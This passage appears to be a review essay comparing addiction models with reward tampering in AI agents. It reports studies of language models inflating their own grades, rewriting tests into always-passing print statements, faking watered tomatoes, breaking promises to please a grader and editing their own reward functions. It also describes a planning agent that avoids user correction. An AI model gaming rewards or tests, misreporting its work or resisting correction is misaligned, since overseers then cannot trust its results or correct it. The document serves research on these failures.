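The agent with the false reward learns a value of 10, after which its error is zero and learning stops. The agent with the faulty update gives the drug a much lower value at first, but that value never settles and passes 10 after about 3,600 doses. An alternative worth 12 would always be better than the false reward, but the value learned through the faulty update would eventually exceed that of any fixed alternative.

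The faults also respond differently to repair. If an engineer fixes the sensor, the next error is −9, and the value falls below 2 after 21 more rewards. Under Redish's equation, weakening the drug does not lower its value as long as any surge remains. But the faulty update would be easier to detect by monitoring prediction errors, because its error never goes away, whereas the agent with the false reward predicts its reward perfectly.

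A false reward has a finite value even if the agent can collect it for ever. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, consider an agent that can always tamper to get the maximum reward of 1. The value of doing so at every step is

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

which is 20 when γ = 0.95. If honest work earns less than 1 on average, tampering is better at every step, however steeply the agent discounts.

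Most formal work on reward tampering describes a false reward, whereas Redish's model of addiction describes a faulty update. Blocking and reduced-dose experiments with cocaine suggest that real drugs may act more like a false reward.

### Tampering by accident or by design

When a rat happens to press a lever that stimulates its brain, the stimulation strengthens whatever the rat has just done, so it presses again without needing to know what the lever does. All the model-free agents in the addiction literature acquire their preference for the drug in this way, by trying it first. A more capable agent might work out that an action would give it control of its reward, and take that action for this reason without having tried it before.

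Researchers disagree about whether training by reward produces agents that seek reward itself. The 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that it need not. Its example is an AI that has received reward for picking up trash and then learns of a button that would deliver reward directly. Training has strengthened its thoughts about trash, not thoughts about getting reward, so it has no reason to press the button. If it did press the button, the reward would reinforce pressing, and the AI might well become addicted.

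The essay compares this to drug addiction. Mathematical proofs that a learner will end up maximizing reward usually assume that it keeps trying every action in every situation. A person who learned like that would have to keep trying cocaine even if they thought it was a bad idea, whereas real people can decide never to start. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* similarly argues that an agent that plans ahead generally has a goal, but that the goal is usually not a high reward signal.

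*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* takes the opposing view. It considers an idealized agent that infers its goal from its rewards. A large reward might mean that the designers liked the state of the world, or that the goal is simply for the reward to arrive. No observation can refute the second interpretation, so the agent may conclude that it should take control of the reward. This argument applies to agents that are still inferring their goal. The AI in the trash example already has goals from its training and does not revise them by interpreting its rewards.

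### Why a planner might leave its reward alone

Even an agent that foresees a chance to tamper may have no reason to take it. In 2007 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an agent able to rewrite its own code should judge every future by its current reward function, not by the one it would have then. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small world in which the agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want only diamonds, but the initial settings mistakenly give +1 for a rock and −1 for a diamond. The agent can flip either setting itself, and if it passes the user, the user corrects both.

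Suppose there are two rocks and one diamond. The table shows the reward per step once everything is in place.

| Plan | Judged by the agent's future settings | Judged by its current settings | What the designers want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the user and collect the rocks | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Make diamonds worth +1, then collect everything | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Pass the user, then collect the diamond | 1 | −1 | 1 |

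A standard agent maximizes the reward it will actually receive, so it tampers with its settings and gets a reward of 3. An agent that evaluates outcomes by its current settings leaves them alone, because it predicts that tampering would lead it to collect a diamond, which those settings penalize.

Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, gives the same reason for not becoming a methamphetamine addict. Hibbard can foresee that addiction would remove the motive to care about health and family. That future is bad by Hibbard's current values, however much the addicted Hibbard might enjoy it. Both the person and the planner predict a change in their own motives and judge that change by their current motives.

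But this kind of planning also protects bad values. In the table, the agent that judges by its current settings avoids the user because a correction would stop it collecting rocks. Someone who already values a drug above everything else could reject treatment by the same reasoning. Everitt and colleagues describe another agent that plans as if its current settings will govern all its later actions, so it has no reason to prevent or cause a change to them. In their example, this agent does not go out of its way to avoid the user. The user corrects it, and it collects the diamond.

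The protection also fails if the agent already values the experience that the drug provides. A person who wants relief from distress can find heroin attractive without any change in motives. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, judging by the current reward function removes the agent's motive to change that function, but not its motive to feed the function false information. Hibbard proposed one solution, which is to base reward on what the agent believes about the world instead of on what it observes. An agent that covered its camera with pictures of diamonds would then earn no reward for them, because it would still know that it had no diamonds.

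In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx suggests that people's minds similarly treat reward as evidence of value, just as they treat signals from the eye as evidence of distance. A manufactured reward would then be like an optical illusion. This may explain why many people do not want an artificial source of pleasure. But knowing about an illusion does not make it disappear, so if a drug raises stored values directly, a user could know that the reward was misleading and still feel drawn to it.

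### An early attempt to build an addicted agent

In *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018) tried to apply Redish's theory to an artificial agent that played Snake, a game in which a snake grows as it eats seeds and dies if it hits a wall or itself. They added a "drug" that gave k times as much reward as a seed but made the snake grow by u cells instead of one, so the game became harder sooner.

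Agents were trained on a board of 64 cells with three versions of the drug. The drug was worthless in the first version, had k = 1.5 and u = 4 in the second, and k = 6 and u = 8 in the third. Agents scored best when the drug was worthless. In the other two versions, they ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but the difference was not significant.

The experiment did not test Redish's theory, because the drug was only a larger reward and learning could cancel its prediction error. The third version also did not meet the paper's own condition for guaranteed addiction, that (k − 1)/γ must exceed 60, since k = 6 and γ = 0.9 give only about 5.6. Meeting it would require k to be above 55, and a second condition requires u to be larger than k. A single dose would then add more than 55 cells to a snake that started with four, nearly filling the board. The lower scores show that a tempting reward with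 delayed harms can trap a learner in a poor strategy, which resembles steep discounting more than a faulty update.

### Evidence from language models

More recent experiments use language models, which developers often train by reinforcement learning after training them to predict text. Africa and Ting trained two small models that graded their own answers. When a model's grade for a summary served as its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the accuracy of the summaries stayed at about 0.05. A model that received an outside grade reached an accuracy of about 0.20. Models also overrated their summaries when their own grades had no effect on reward, but by less (0.55, compared with 0.92).

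This is a clear case of a false reward. The training method compared each reward with a running average of earlier ones, so the learning signal shrank towards zero as the reward levelled off near its maximum. The experiment does not show that the models foresaw anything, since training would reinforce high grades even if the first ones came by chance.

Other models have tampered with the tests that score their code. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), researchers let models edit the testing program during training, and the models replaced real checks with print statements that always passed. The researchers set up this situation to study it and do not present it as normal practice. *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment* discusses a 2025 study by Anthropic and Redwood Research that is closer to normal practice, in which a model learned to cheat in coding environments that Anthropic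 had used for real training. Other misbehaviour appeared at the same point.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested language models in simple grid worlds. In one, the agent's task is to water tomatoes, but it can also make dry tomatoes look watered, which works like a delusion box. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini earned an observed reward of 13.3 but a true reward of only 3.4. Training smaller models directly on observed reward widened the gap between the two. These models were competent enough to find a rewarding strategy quickly, but stopped exploring before they found a safer one. Ognibene's simulated agents became addicted in much the same way.

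The best evidence that models can knowingly pursue reward comes from Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training, and trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. One set said that the grader, the automated process that scores the model, rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set said the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task.

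| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's choice depended heavily on what it believed about the grader, which would not happen if training had only strengthened a fixed response. The pattern may not be limited to o3. OpenAI reports that training versions of several other leading models also reason about what the grader will reward without special prompting.

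Evidence that models spontaneously tamper with a grader is weaker than evidence that they try to please one. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment in which models that had practised on increasingly easy-to-cheat tasks rewrote their own reward functions without being trained to. They did so in less than 1% of cases, but further training did not eliminate the behaviour. In the review's assessment, the evidence is weak but positive, and the main uncertainty is whether models would do this under natural conditions.

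### Where the comparison breaks down

Software that overwrites a reward changes one number at an exact moment, whereas a drug acts for minutes or hours and can alter the learning system itself, as the opioid seems to have done in Lehmann's rats. Ring and Orseau point out that their reward-maximizing agent, unlike a human drug user, can still reason and receive information while it uses the delusion box. They see a closer resemblance to drug users in the agents that pursue a goal or predict their observations, because those agents have to shut out information about the real world.

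Artificial agents also have no bodily needs unless a designer adds them. A delusion box that shows a reward of 1 today will show the same reward tomorrow, without tolerance or withdrawal. Ring and Orseau argue that a reward-maximizing agent with a delusion box would behave like an agent whose only aim was to survive if the outside world could alter its code, because it must stay intact to keep receiving its reward. Addiction often works against survival. Wireheaded rats neglected food and sleep, and people keep using drugs that are destroying their health.

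Reward tampering is a failure by the designers' standards, and the agent may have no conflict about it. Many people with addictions, however, want to stop, so their drug use is a failure by their own standards. An agent with a single reward and a single set of values cannot represent this conflict, but Keramati and Gutkin's hierarchy can, because its levels assign different values to the drug.

A person learns from every dose, but most language models stop learning when their training ends. If a model in everyday use tampers with a test, nothing strengthens its tendency to do so again unless the developer later trains it on a record of what it did. The escalation in Redish's model could therefore happen during training but not afterwards. Everitt and colleagues' analysis assumes an agent that learns while in use, though they expect many of their results to carry over in some form to agents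 that learn in a separate phase. Højmark and colleagues warn that a model can still keep a tendency to seek reward after training and act on it when no reward is available. Such a model would be more like someone with a fixed belief about whom they have to please than someone whose addiction is getting worse.
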